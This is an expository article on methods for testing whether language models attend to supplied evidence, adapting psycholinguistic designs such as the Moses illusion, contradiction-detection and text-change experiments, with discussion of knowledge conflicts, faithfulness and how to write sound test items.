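# Testing whether language models read the evidence they are given: methods from research on good-enough human comprehension

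## Good-enough comprehension and the problem of unread evidence

Good-enough comprehension is the view, in the psychology of language, that people build a representation of a text that suffices for the task at hand but may be incomplete or wrong. For example, when asked "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", including people who know that in the Bible it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, or semantic illusion, in which someone answers a question without noticing that it contains a wrong but related term, despite knowing the right one. *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) explains that people understand enough to see that the question concerns a biblical figure in the story of the ark, but not enough to register that Moses is the wrong one.

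A language model can make a similar mistake when it is given a text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that first stated, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. The models sometimes answered from the prompt and sometimes gave the capital they had learned in training, as if the first sentence were missing. Ignoring the prompt may seem sensible when it is false, as with Poland, but the paper also describes a case in which the model should clearly follow the text. A model trained before the summer of 2026 has learned that Argentina's men are the football world champions. If a user says that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final and then asks who the champions are, the user wants the answer to be Spain, but the model may still answer Argentina.

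What the two cases share is an answer that stays the same when a detail of the text changes. People answer "two" whether the question names Noah or Moses; the model answers "Argentina" with or without the news of the final. Knowledge plays opposite parts in them, though. The person has the right knowledge and fails to use it on the question. The model has outdated knowledge and uses it where the text should have displaced it. (Models can also fail the human way round: according to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), early or smaller ones often answered "two" to the Moses question itself.)

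### Two accounts of partial understanding

Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro put forward the good-enough account in *Good enough representations in language comprehension* (2002). They challenged the assumption that the mind works out the meaning of a sentence by a fixed procedure, which combines the meanings of the words according to the grammar and produces a complete and accurate result. Their objection starts from what people use language for. A listener usually has to give a fitting reply, carry out an action, or just nod at the right moment, and rarely has to prove that they understood.

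Ferreira and Patson use the sentence "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars", in which either person could have the binoculars. Older theories disagree about how readers decide who has them but agree that readers do decide, perhaps by recalling that singers on stage seldom need binoculars. On the good-enough account, a reader may never decide, since in ordinary conversation the answer may not matter and the next sentence is already arriving. The account also allows for misunderstanding. In a garden-path sentence, the opening invites a reading that later words rule out. After reading one such sentence, "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", many people believe that Mary bathed the baby.

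Ferreira and colleagues also suspected that experiments hide the effect. People in a laboratory expect questions, so they read more carefully than they would at home. A similar concern applies to testing language models, because a prompt that warns of errors sets a different task from one that only asks a question.

Anthony Sanford and Patrick Sturt published a closely related account in the same year, based on depth of processing. According to the summary in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007), a thesis that Sanford supervised, readers may leave many of the processes of comprehension unfinished, and a full analysis is often neither necessary nor desirable. How deeply someone reads also changes from moment to moment, depending partly on the wording of the text. One of their examples is "Mary bought a brand new Hitachi radio. It was in Selfridge's window." The text doesn't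 specify whether Mary bought the radio in the window or another of the same model, and readers do not seem to mind.

Following a later paper by Sanford and Graesser, Bohan distinguishes three terms that often appear together in this literature. *Shallow processing* is processing that the reader could have taken further in other circumstances. It can produce an *underspecified* representation, which leaves some distinctions unmade. For "Every kid is up a tree", such a representation would not specify whether there is one tree or many. Whether a representation is *good enough* depends on the task. Someone who only needs to know that the children are off the ground does not need to know how many trees there are.

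Sanford and Sturt also predict that people read the focused part of a sentence more closely, meaning the part its wording marks as new or important. *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, by Sanford, Sturt and colleagues, reports evidence from showing people a short passage twice with one word changed, such as a man's hat becoming a cap or a dog. People noticed large changes of meaning more often than small ones, and changes to focused words more often than changes to unfocused ones. This half of the theory is more useful for testing because it suggests where in a document a planted error is likely to go unnoticed.

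### Three claims, unevenly supported

The 2002 paper became very widely cited, but citations are not evidence that its account has been well tested. A review covering the next two decades distinguishes three claims in the account.

Readers sometimes leave ambiguities unresolved. Swets and colleagues (2008) timed people reading ambiguous sentences, such as one about "the maid of the princess who scratched herself in public", where either woman may have done the scratching. People read these faster than matched sentences in which the grammar settles who did it. That is hard to explain if readers always stop to choose between the meanings.

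Another claim is that readers use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give the right meaning without a full grammatical analysis. One such rule in English is to take the first noun as the doer of the action. This works for "the man bit the dog" but fails for "the dog was bitten by the man".

The remaining claim, and the most important here, is that people process deeply only when the task requires it. Swets and colleagues gave readers the same sentences but varied the questions they expected. Only readers who expected superficial questions read ambiguous sentences faster than unambiguous ones. The advantage disappeared for readers who expected questions about the scratching.

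To assess these claims, the reviewer started with the 531 works that Scopus listed in November 2022 as citing the 2002 paper. The reviewer first excluded books, chapters and reviews, then studies that cited the paper only in the introduction or only in the discussion, reasoning that a real test of the account would cite it in both. (The printed counts for these exclusions sum to more than 531, so some works presumably fell into two categories.) Of the 81 remaining studies, 60 concerned children or patients, and only 21 directly tested at least one of the claims in healthy adults. Eleven of those 21 addressed ambiguity, five addressed heuristics and eight addressed the task, with some overlap. Most of the other citations were passing mentions or post hoc explanations of unexpected results.

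The reviewer judged the evidence to be mixed. Unresolved ambiguity and dependence on the task had the strongest support, while the claim that people rely on heuristics had the weakest, partly because nobody had specified which heuristics they use. Even the better-supported claims have problems. Logačev and Vasishth (2016) fitted computational models to the data of Swets and colleagues and concluded that underspecification, if it happens at all, is rare. Bader and Meng (2018) found German speakers who correctly judged whether a sentence was plausible but then misidentified who had done what in it, which looks more like a failure of memory when answering than a failure to read.

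The reviewer's deeper complaint is that the account is too vague to be proved wrong. If people read carefully in some experiment, a defender can always reply that the task must have required it, because the account has no stopping rule that states in advance how much processing a given task needs. The reviewer calls the account a guiding principle rather than a theory, which seems right.

It would therefore be a mistake to explain a language model's errors by calling its comprehension "good enough". The experimental designs can still be used, because they don't depend on the theory being true. They need carefully matched materials on which a careful reader and a careless one should give different answers. Such materials are possible because the errors have a pattern, so researchers can build an item around the particular wrong answer a careless reader should give. *When language comprehension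 goes wrong for the right reasons* attributes a good share of human misunderstanding to the preferences of the language processor rather than to random error.

### Where a model's answer can come from

A language model can answer from remembered knowledge or from supplied evidence. Remembered knowledge is whatever the model can answer from training alone, without a supplied document. Researchers usually call this parametric knowledge because, as Augenstein (2026) puts it in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, the model encodes it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supplied evidence is the passage or documents that someone places in the model's input.

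The evidence may come from a user who pastes in a contract, but often a piece of software supplies it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents, picks out those that seem relevant, and gives them to the model together with the question. This is attractive because a model's remembered knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and replacing a document costs much less than retraining the model. But retrieval is only useful if the model's answer depends on the documents.

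A question may therefore have two candidate answers. The document answer is the one the supplied text supports, and the remembered answer is the one the model gives with no text. For the altered sentence about Poland, the document answer is London and the remembered answer is Warsaw. Researchers call this contradiction between supplied evidence and remembered knowledge a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes the setting as a factual query with conflicting information placed before it.

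Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied evidence supports an answer. For models that write out their reasoning, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) defines a step as faithful to its context if every claim in it is either directly supported by the supplied references or can be validly deduced from them. A faithful answer can still be false: the altered prompt supports "London", which is false, so the true answer, "Warsaw", is unfaithful. Faithfulness to the evidence also differs from what Pham and colleagues call process faithfulness, which concerns whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer.

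*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that several recent models followed a lone contradicting document nearly every time, so models do not ignore documents as a rule. Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models resist the text they receive. Real retrieved documents seldom contradict what a model remembers. This is reassuring about everyday accuracy, but it makes the failure hard to see, because when text and memory agree, a model that skipped the document gives the same answer as one that used it.

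### Telling whether the text made a difference

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it used the text. Pham and colleagues had people check written reasoning step by step against the source passages. Of the chains of reasoning that contained at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer. They had selected difficult cases on which automated judges disagreed, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that unfaithful reasoning can easily lead to a correct answer. Some correct answers came from memorized information that happened to match the passage.

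Their collection also contains failures that can be explained without a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. A passage on the battle of Borodino stated that the French had won, but one model answered that the Russians had won, citing a clause about the Russian army having withstood the attack. In another case, the passage gave the era in which the Circus Maximus was built, but the model answered that the references did not mention it.

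A better method is to change the text so that a reader who attends to it must give a different answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with well-known riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the trick is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick and counting the days is enough. Across 30 such pairs, nine models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. The models ran without extended reasoning, which might have helped. People scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so a test using only the genuine riddles would have made the models look like the better readers. The more closely a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered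 version.

This pairing of texts gives a workable definition of shallow reading as answering in a way that does not depend on details of the text that should have changed the answer. To detect it, an evaluator needs two versions of a text that differ in one detail, and a question whose correct answer differs between them. A model that gives the same answer to both has read shallowly. The task determines which details should change the answer. If a document says that the capital of Poland is London, then London is the right answer when the model is told to answer only from the document, but not when it is asked for the true capital.

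The definition describes behaviour and leaves the cause open. Other writers use "shallow" to describe something inside the reader. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), for example, applies it to the kind of representation that the brain's core language system builds, and likens early models such as GPT-2 to that system. An unchanged answer can't show that a model's representation is shallow in this sense. A model that answers "Warsaw" may have lost the sentence about London, or it may have registered the sentence and rejected it as false. Similarly, a reader who says that Moses took two of each animal may have missed the wrong name, or may have noticed it and answered the question you meant to ask. Psycholinguists call this second possibility noisy-channel inference, in which the reader assumes that a sentence contains a slip and takes it to mean what the writer probably meant.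 This is often sensible, as when a speaker talks of having left a briefcase "in the cigar", an example from Ferreira and Patson.

Missing knowledge is one of the easier causes to exclude. In a closed-book check, researchers ask the model the question without the document to find out what it already knows. Fouilhé and colleagues show why this check is needed. Small models in their study almost never named a book's author from memory when the prompt named a different one. Several of these models could not name a single author correctly even without conflicting text, so their lack of knowledge could be mistaken for careful attention to the text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of a semantic illusion for models. A wrong answer counts only if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training.

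An evaluator therefore starts by choosing a test, which might be a question with a wrong name in it, a passage that contradicts itself, a sentence whose grammar goes against expectation, or a document that differs from what the model memorized in training. The evaluator then chooses what to vary, such as how close the wrong term is in meaning to the right one, or whether the critical word is in focus. The question also has to be worded carefully, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording it could shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. Before scoring the results, the evaluator has to rule out other causes of a wrong answer. The score must count both hits, where the model flags an error that is there, and false alarms, where it flags an error in a sound text, because a model that flagged an error in every document would catch every planted mistake.

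## Questions that contain a wrong name or detail

The Moses question comes from a test that psychologists have used since 1981. The experimenter puts one wrong word into a question and records whether the reader objects or answers. This design is the easiest to run on a language model because the question is a single sentence and the reader needs no document to know the correct word.

In Hannon and Daneman (2001), the sound version of one question is "Snoopy is a black and white dog in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?", and the answer is *Peanuts*. Two other versions change only the word "dog". One uses "cat", a strong impostor, which means a wrong term close in meaning to the right one. The other uses "mouse", a weak impostor, which is less close in meaning.

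Each reader normally sees only one version. The experimenter tells the reader to answer the question, or to say "wrong" if it contains an error, and usually gives an example of such an error. Afterwards, the experimenter asks directly what kind of animal Snoopy is.

| Critical word | Correct reply | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| dog (sound) | "Peanuts" | "wrong" (a false alarm) |
| cat (strong impostor) | "wrong" | "Peanuts" (the illusion) |
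| mouse (weak impostor) | "wrong" | "Peanuts" (the illusion) |

Someone who answers "Peanuts" to the cat question and later says that Snoopy is a dog has fallen for the illusion. If the person thinks Snoopy is a cat, the experimenter drops the trial. Using two impostors makes the results easier to interpret. A reader who objects to "mouse" but accepts "cat" must have understood some of the word's meaning. If readers accept both at the same rate, the word may have had no influence on their answers.

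### What people miss

Erickson and Mattson (1981) ran the first experiments. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a thesis that tabulates two decades of this research, reports their design and results. Participants saw four distorted questions on a screen for five seconds each. They knew that some questions might be unanswerable, yet they answered 52.3% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and asked people to judge them true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

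They then varied the impostor. People who accepted Moses on the ark did not accept Nixon. For this third experiment, Büttner lists an illusion rate of 35.8% for the original impostors, while Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, give 52.3%, the same figure as for the first experiment. Both report that an unrelated name removes the illusion. Büttner's table also shows the risk of using only four questions. People missed impostors that only sounded like the right word 13.5% of the time on average, but the rates for the individual questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%.

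Later experiments used more items and confirmed the effect of meaning. Hannon and Daneman had people read each question aloud from a screen and respond as fast as they could. When the rest of the question gave a strong context, people correctly objected to 53% of strong impostors and 64% of weak ones. With a weaker context, the figures were 56% and 68%. Closeness in meaning therefore lowered detection by about 12 percentage points, but people still missed weak impostors, such as a cartoon mouse in place of a dog, about a third of the time. Hannon and Daneman also found that how easily people could access stored knowledge was the better predictor of how they handled strong impostors, while working-memory span was the better predictor when the context was strong.

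An impostor can also share part of the right name. Shafto and MacKay's *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000) used questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually treated these as valid, though they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. The Armstrong illusion occurred as often as the Moses illusion in the same sentences. Impostors close in both meaning and sound fooled people even more often, which the paper calls the mega-Moses illusion. By Büttner's figures, people got 70% of the Moses questions and 51% of the mega-Moses questions right, compared with 91% for unrelated impostors. Büttner points out that the surname Armstrong, taken alone, fits the moon landing perfectly, so the Armstrong illusion may not come from similar sound. There was also no knowledge check, so some of the errors may have occurred because people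 didn't know the facts.

Barton and Sanford (1993) used a task closer to ordinary reading. They described an air crash in a short paragraph and then asked where the survivors should be buried. This question hardly needs a knowledge check, since everyone knows that survivors are alive, but only 60% of people objected. When the question was about burying the "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", only 17.5% did. A later section discusses why people miss the error so much more often when the word merely presupposes that someone is alive. When the question was about the "surviving dead", only 23% noticed anything wrong.

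The scenario strongly affected how often people noticed the error. When the question was placed among others about social issues, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the error if the scenario was a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% if it was a bicycle crash. A plane crash brings burials to mind more readily than a bicycle crash does, so people seem to have checked the wrong word less closely when its context fitted the question better. In another experiment, adding information relevant to the place of burial lowered detection from 76% to 49%.

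### The partial-match account and its rivals

Reder and Kusbit (1991) proposed that people compare the terms of a question with memory and accept a partial match. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) explain that people rarely meet a fact twice in the same words, so a reader who insisted on a perfect match would fail to answer many reasonable questions. Readers instead apply a criterion for how much overlap is enough in the situation. They accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but they reject Nixon.

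Much of the support for this account comes from ruling out other explanations. One is that people notice that Moses is wrong but answer "two" anyway to be cooperative. Reder and Kusbit tested this by giving people one of two instructions. Under the "gist" instruction, they were to overlook any distortion and answer the question the experimenter evidently meant. Under the "literal" instruction, they were to say "can't say" to distorted questions. If people normally notice the error and choose to ignore it, reporting it should be easier than overlooking it, but it was harder. In the first experiment, people replied correctly to about 76% of questions under the gist instruction but 62% under the literal one, where they were also slower. Accuracy under the literal instruction was only 42% when many other facts were associated with the thing asked about.

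Speckmann and Unkelbach were not fully convinced by this, since the gist instruction might help people simply by matching how they usually read. Their own test included "can't say" among the four answer options for every question, so readers who noticed an error could report it. The 98 participants still chose the "Moses" answer for 49% of distorted questions. In further experiments, they paid people for correct answers and took money away for wrong ones. This reduced the illusion only slightly, so laziness explains little of it. Cooperation may still matter in a weaker way, perhaps because trusting readers accept a looser match. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite experiments in which a fishy smell, which people associate with suspicion, made the illusion less common.

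A reader might also fail to take in the wrong word. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and recorded how long people spent on each word. If people missed "Moses" because they skipped over the name, they should have spent less time on it when the illusion occurred, but if anything they spent slightly longer. Similarly, Shafto and MacKay found that people had not misheard "Louis Armstrong".

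The remaining rival explanation is that people know about Noah but don't retrieve enough of the story to notice the clash. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had people study the facts just before the questions. Studying helped them answer, and in one experiment raised correct replies under the literal instruction from 56% to 69%. But the illusion rate only fell from 35% to 31%, a difference too small to count as an effect, so having just studied the facts didn't protect people from accepting a near miss.

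These tests don't rule out partial matching, and Kamas and colleagues found some direct evidence for it. Before the distorted question, they asked another question that was about a difference between the impostor and the right term, about a similarity between them, or irrelevant. According to Büttner's table, the illusion rate was 30% after a question about a difference, 41% after one about a similarity, and 42% after an irrelevant one. This suggests that people match individual features of a person or thing, such as being a biblical figure, and that drawing attention to a distinguishing feature helps them reject the impostor.

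Like the good-enough view, the account does not specify in advance how closely people will check. It can therefore predict that more people will miss the cat than the mouse, but not that half will miss the cat.

It also needs to allow for errors that people partly notice. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people to answer questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then to answer again with no time limit. On distorted questions, people were right 20% of the time at first and 36% after thinking. Close to half of those who ended up with the right answer to a distorted question had already given it in the rushed stage, so spotting the error does not always take deliberation. When people got a distorted question wrong on the first attempt, their confidence averaged 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to undistorted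 questions. They had apparently detected the error to some degree, but not enough to change their answer.

In three studies, Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether a typo or missing word near a wrong name makes readers more alert and so more likely to catch the name. The extra error seemed to distract people from the wrong name, and there was no clear evidence that noticing it made them read more deeply. An accidental error in only one version of a test item can therefore change an evaluator's results, as can text garbled by a scanner.

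### Tests on language models

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave Hannon and Daneman's questions to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They used 54 sentences in all three versions, told the models to answer or say "wrong", and ran each item a thousand times. ChatGPT never said "wrong" to a sound question, but it did to 13% of strong impostors and 17% of weak ones.

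Cai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT, like people, tends to gloss over an error when the wrong word is close in meaning. The evidence for this is thin. ChatGPT's report rates for strong and weak impostors differ by only four percentage points, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed items that earlier papers had printed as examples. ChatGPT also objected far less often than people did. It let through more than 80% of both strong and weak impostors, while people objected to more than half of the same kinds of impostor. We cannot tell from the report rate alone how often ChatGPT lacked the relevant fact. Vicuna flagged only 2.2% of strong impostors and 1.7% of weak ones, which is too few to show a pattern that could be compared with the human one.

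For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 50 new questions, including one about which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid", although the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the model as having fallen for the illusion only if it knew the correct location.

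GPT-3-davinci-003, a predecessor of ChatGPT, accepted the error in 72% of the questions and got 18% right. Smaller and earlier models mostly gave answers that made no sense or showed that they lacked the facts, so the illusion at first became more common as models improved. It then became much rarer, with ChatGPT-3.5 catching 74% of the errors and ChatGPT-4 catching 88%. People who answered the same questions caught the error in 26% of them and accepted it in 64%.

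Hagendorff and colleagues speculate that additional training on human feedback may have contributed to the jump. They doubt that model size explains it, because ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about as large as davinci-003. The chat models did not write out any reasoning before answering these questions, so written reasoning cannot explain the improvement either.

An early ChatGPT flagged at most 17% of errors in one paper and 74% in the other. The papers used different versions of the model, but their tests also differed. Cai and colleagues changed a word that hardly matters to the answer, since nobody needs to know Snoopy's species to name the comic strip. Some questions in the other set depend on the error, such as one that asks where whales have their gills, when whales have none. The form of the reply may also matter. Cai and colleagues offered a choice between answering and saying "wrong",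 whereas ChatGPT-4 could tell Hagendorff and colleagues both that the church is in Barcelona and that Gaudí designed it. Correcting the error and answering the question is the most useful reply for a user, but a test that requires one or the other doesn't allow it.

Instructions also make a large difference. Asking davinci-003 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its accuracy from 18% to 54%. Instructions help people too. In a Dutch experiment that Büttner lists, participants missed 33% of distortions when told to balance speed and accuracy, but 18% when told to put accuracy first. The test is therefore worth running both with and without a warning, to learn whether a model is able to find an error and whether it does so unprompted.

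These models are all out of date, and their scores don't show how a model of late 2026 would do. The chat models' results suggest that simple distorted questions were already becoming too easy in 2023. Familiar wording can still mislead models, however. *Deflating Deflationism* compares the Moses illusion with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Models still gave this answer to an altered version in which the mother had died. In 2026, the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues misled models in much the same way.

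### Writing good items

Readers can notice the error only if they know the correct fact. Kamas and colleagues used common-knowledge questions and removed outdated ones, but participants answered only about 76% of the follow-up questions correctly. The analysis therefore left out almost a quarter of the trials. Knowledge also varies by country. Speckmann and Unkelbach reused 26 American questions but had to write 14 new ones to suit German students.

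Beucler and colleagues note two problems with checking people's knowledge after the test. Participants may be tired by then, and having read about Moses on the ark makes them worse at recalling Noah. A model has neither problem if the evaluator asks the follow-up question in a new session, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. The check should cover the detail that the impostor replaced, because a model that can name *Peanuts* may not know that Snoopy is a dog.

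The distorted question must also have no true answer, which is one of the criteria Kamas and colleagues set. This criterion is easy to break by accident. In one item from the list Beucler and colleagues used, the task is to name the kimono-clad courtesans who entertain Chinese men, where the undistorted version has "Japanese". "Geisha" is a defensible answer because a geisha may well have Chinese guests, so a model that gives it has not necessarily misread the question.

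Choosing impostors by intuition is also risky, because the writer of an item is a poor judge of how similar two words will seem to others. Beucler and colleagues had 25 people rate how similar each distorted question was to the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The strong versions averaged 39 and the weak ones 23, and the strong version scored higher for every item. They avoided completely unrelated words as weak impostors, choosing Goliath rather than Kennedy in the question about the ark. Ratings from people are only a starting point for a test on models, since words that seem similar to a person may not be similar for a model.

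Tests of language models need new distortions. Many web pages and papers explain the Moses question, so a model can answer it correctly because it has learned about the trick. The Snoopy item has the same problem, since papers have printed all its versions. Swapping in another name may not be enough. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that even a minor variation on a known task can count as contamination, and that nobody has settled how different a task must be to avoid this. It is safer to start from a well-known fact that no published illusion uses and to keep the finished items off the web.

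Every distorted question also needs a matching undistorted version to reveal false alarms. All 50 of the questions from Hagendorff and colleagues contained an error, so their results cannot show whether the chat models had become better at finding errors or just more willing to report them. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's multiple-choice experiment, people raised false alarms by choosing "can't say" for about 11% of undistorted questions. Kamas and colleagues found that some apparent improvements in detection came from people being more willing to report errors, a problem discussed in the section on scoring. The undistorted questions should be about as common as the distorted ones and mixed in with them, and a model should see each version in a fresh session so that one does not give away the other.

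Finally, the reply options need to separate an unanswerable question from an unknown answer. In an example from Beucler and colleagues, someone asked for the name of Barack Obama's oldest son should reply that the question can't be answered in this form, because Obama has no son. Someone who is asked for the name of Obama's oldest daughter and has forgotten it should choose "don't know". An evaluator who lets a model reply freely has to make the same distinction when scoring, and should record separately the replies that point out the error and then answer anyway.

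### From a question to a document

A distorted question tests whether the reader checks a text against memory. With supplied evidence, as in the World Cup example, the text may be right and the memory wrong. Being good at noticing distortions doesn't guarantee being good at accepting evidence that contradicts memory, and might even interfere with it. A model that checks every statement against what it already knows would notice that Moses wasn't on the ark, but the same habit might lead it to reject the evidence that Spain had won.

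The test question is also very short, and the wrong word is only a few words away from the thing asked about, so the model has nothing to search for and little to keep track of. Passing shows that one word in a short question can affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show that a word on page 40 of a contract would. Barton and Sanford's results give some reason for caution, at least about human readers, since a few words of relevant background were enough to make people less likely to notice the wrong word.

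To make the test more like document reading, an evaluator can put the true fact in the document and the error in the question. Suppose a maintenance report describes a pump that failed in March because a seal had cracked. The accurate question is why the pump failed in March, and the distorted one is why it failed in May. Because the pump is invented, the model can get the month only from the report and should give no answer without it. April might be a stronger impostor than May, and a different year a weaker one, but the evaluator would have to test whether this is true for models.

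If the model answers the distorted question by saying that a seal had cracked and doesn't mention the date, it may have missed the mismatch or corrected it without saying so. Either way, if the user believes there was a second failure in May, the answer confirms a mistake that the report could have cleared up.

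## Passages that contradict themselves or change by one word

In the pump example, the error was in the question, but it can also be in the document. If one sentence of the maintenance report dates the failure to March and another dates it to May, a reader can see the problem without knowing anything about pumps. Psychologists have tested people on passages like this since the 1970s. They have also shown people the same passage twice with one word changed. In both designs the text contains what the reader needs, so missing knowledge explains fewer of the mistakes.

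### Contradictions that readers miss

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, studied people who believe they have understood a text when they haven't. They counted this illusion as present when a reader missed a contradiction and then rated their understanding of the text as high. In an early study, 24 students read a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in visual perception, in which a late passage contradicted something the earlier ones implied. Of these students, 92% were fairly or very certain that they had understood the late passage. In a second study the figure was 95%, and in interviews afterwards nobody said they had noticed the contradiction but not mentioned it.

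Readers had to draw an inference to find those contradictions. The main experiment used simpler ones, in which the last two sentences of a text contradicted each other directly. In a text about politics, for example, one sentence reported unexplained swings in party support and the next offered an explanation for "this stability". The researchers told 94 students to search for contradictions and went through a practice text with them. The students could reread as much as they liked. To get credit, they had to write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain the conflict.

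Some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while others read two introductory paragraphs first. The wording also varied. It presented the contradictory information either as something already known ("this stability") or as something new ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). The counts in the paper give these detection rates:

| Contradictory information worded as | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
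|---|---|---|
| already known | 89% | 64% |
| new | 68% | 38% |

In the hardest condition, 62% of students missed a contradiction between neighbouring sentences even though they were looking for one. Most of them were also confident, as 51% of all students in that condition both missed the contradiction and rated their understanding as 3 or 4 out of 4.

Students with longer texts raised false alarms about the last two sentences of sound texts slightly more often (19%) than students with short texts did (15%), which suggests that they hadn't become more reluctant to call something a contradiction. The numbers of students who had the illusion on both contradictory texts, on one or on neither were close to what chance would produce if everyone in a group were equally likely to have it, so the misses didn't come from a few careless students.

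Glenberg and colleagues explain the results by how readers connect sentences. A phrase like "this stability" refers back to something, so the reader looks for it and finds the opposite. When information is presented as new, the reader just adds it without looking back. Extra paragraphs give the reader more places to attach a sentence without meeting the conflict. This is plausible, but in two of the three texts the wordings also differ in another way. The text on the Black Death first reports that the disease left landlords short of workers. The "new" version then says that the number of available workers rose because the disease broke the bond between serfs and lords. The other version mentions a rise without giving a reason. The reason may make the contradictory claim easier to accept.

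The paper explains readers' confidence separately, proposing that they assume they understand until something signals a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. An unnoticed contradiction gives no such signal. If this is right, a reader's confidence is poor evidence that the text was consistent.

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) found that many readers failed to notice contradictory statements in a brief paragraph. In a later recall test, these readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others explained the contradiction away. Someone who read that a process needs heat and also that it needs cold might, for instance, remember two different processes.

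Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with Kintsch's construction-integration model. In this model, a sentence first activates many ideas, some irrelevant. The ideas best connected to one another then gain strength while the rest fade. A statement that doesn't fit the reader's overall picture can therefore fade too. Otero and Kintsch think the failures occur because readers trust that picture, or their prior beliefs, too much. They see this as normal comprehension, except that readers exaggerate the extra weight they usually give to important statements.

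Language models can explain away oddities in a text. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked two small models to invent situations in which odd sentences would make sense. People's ratings of how much sense the sentences made, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from about 3.9 to about 5.3 after they read the invented situations. But the models did this on request, so the result doesn't measure how often models explain away contradictions in the documents they read.

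*What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes two reasons a child may miss a contradiction. The child may not hold both statements in memory, or may hold both but never compare them. The children in *Realizing That You Don't Understand* seem to have had the second problem. Even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable proportion of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, although they recalled the information well when asked.

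### The view that readers always check

According to the validation view, people check what they read for consistency all the time, although these results might suggest that they don't. Richter and Singer (2017) define validation as the reader's continuous assessment of whether a message is accurate, consistent and congruent. Much of the evidence comes from reading times, since people tend to slow down at a sentence that conflicts with an earlier one. Edward O'Brien and Anne Cook have proposed a version in which the checking is automatic and can continue after the reader has moved on, so a conflict may not affect reading until later in the text.

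Slowing down at an inconsistency doesn't mean a reader has noticed it, though. *Text validation* reports an experiment in which people judged whether sentences were consistent with a text, instead of just reading them at their own pace. They overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. A further experiment turned the same sentences into direct questions, and people answered the questions based on inconsistent sentences about as accurately as the others. People missed many of the inconsistencies even though they apparently had the information they needed to find them.

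This makes the two bodies of evidence easier to reconcile, because readers can slow down at a conflict without noticing it. An evaluator who looks only at a model's replies is like an experimenter who collects judgments but not reading times.

### One word changed between two readings

Text-change detection tests how much detail a reader has kept. The reader sees a passage twice, with the text removed in between, and reports whether a word changed and, if so, which one. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford, Stewart and Dawydiak (2004) replaced a word with one close in meaning, such as "cider" with "beer", or distant in meaning, such as "cider" with "music". They also varied whether the changed word was in focus.

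Focus helped people notice the close changes but made no difference to the distant ones, because people can store a word's meaning in more or less detail. Someone who remembers the cider only as a drink has no reason to notice a change to beer, but will still notice a change to music. Focus leads the reader to store the more specific meaning.

Detection rates can be low even when the change matters to the story. Bohan describes an experiment by Koh and colleagues that used a passage that began with John and Mary going to an Italian restaurant. When the passage was shown a second time, "they" in the next sentence became "he" or "she". People noticed 44% of these changes when the sentence described something one person might do without the other, such as enjoying the food, and 38.7% when it described something one person can do for both, such as asking for a table.

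Bohan and Filik, in *Perspective effects during reading*, added a comprehension question. Their 32 students read 24 short stories with one changed word each, mixed with 48 others so that half of all the passages contained a change. The font changed between showings so that students couldn't spot the new word by its appearance. Each student read from the point of view of one character and answered a question about that character. Students answered 95% of these questions correctly, but they noticed fewer changes when the word concerned the other character or when the new word was close in meaning to the original. A good comprehension score therefore doesn't show that the reader has retained details the questions didn't cover.

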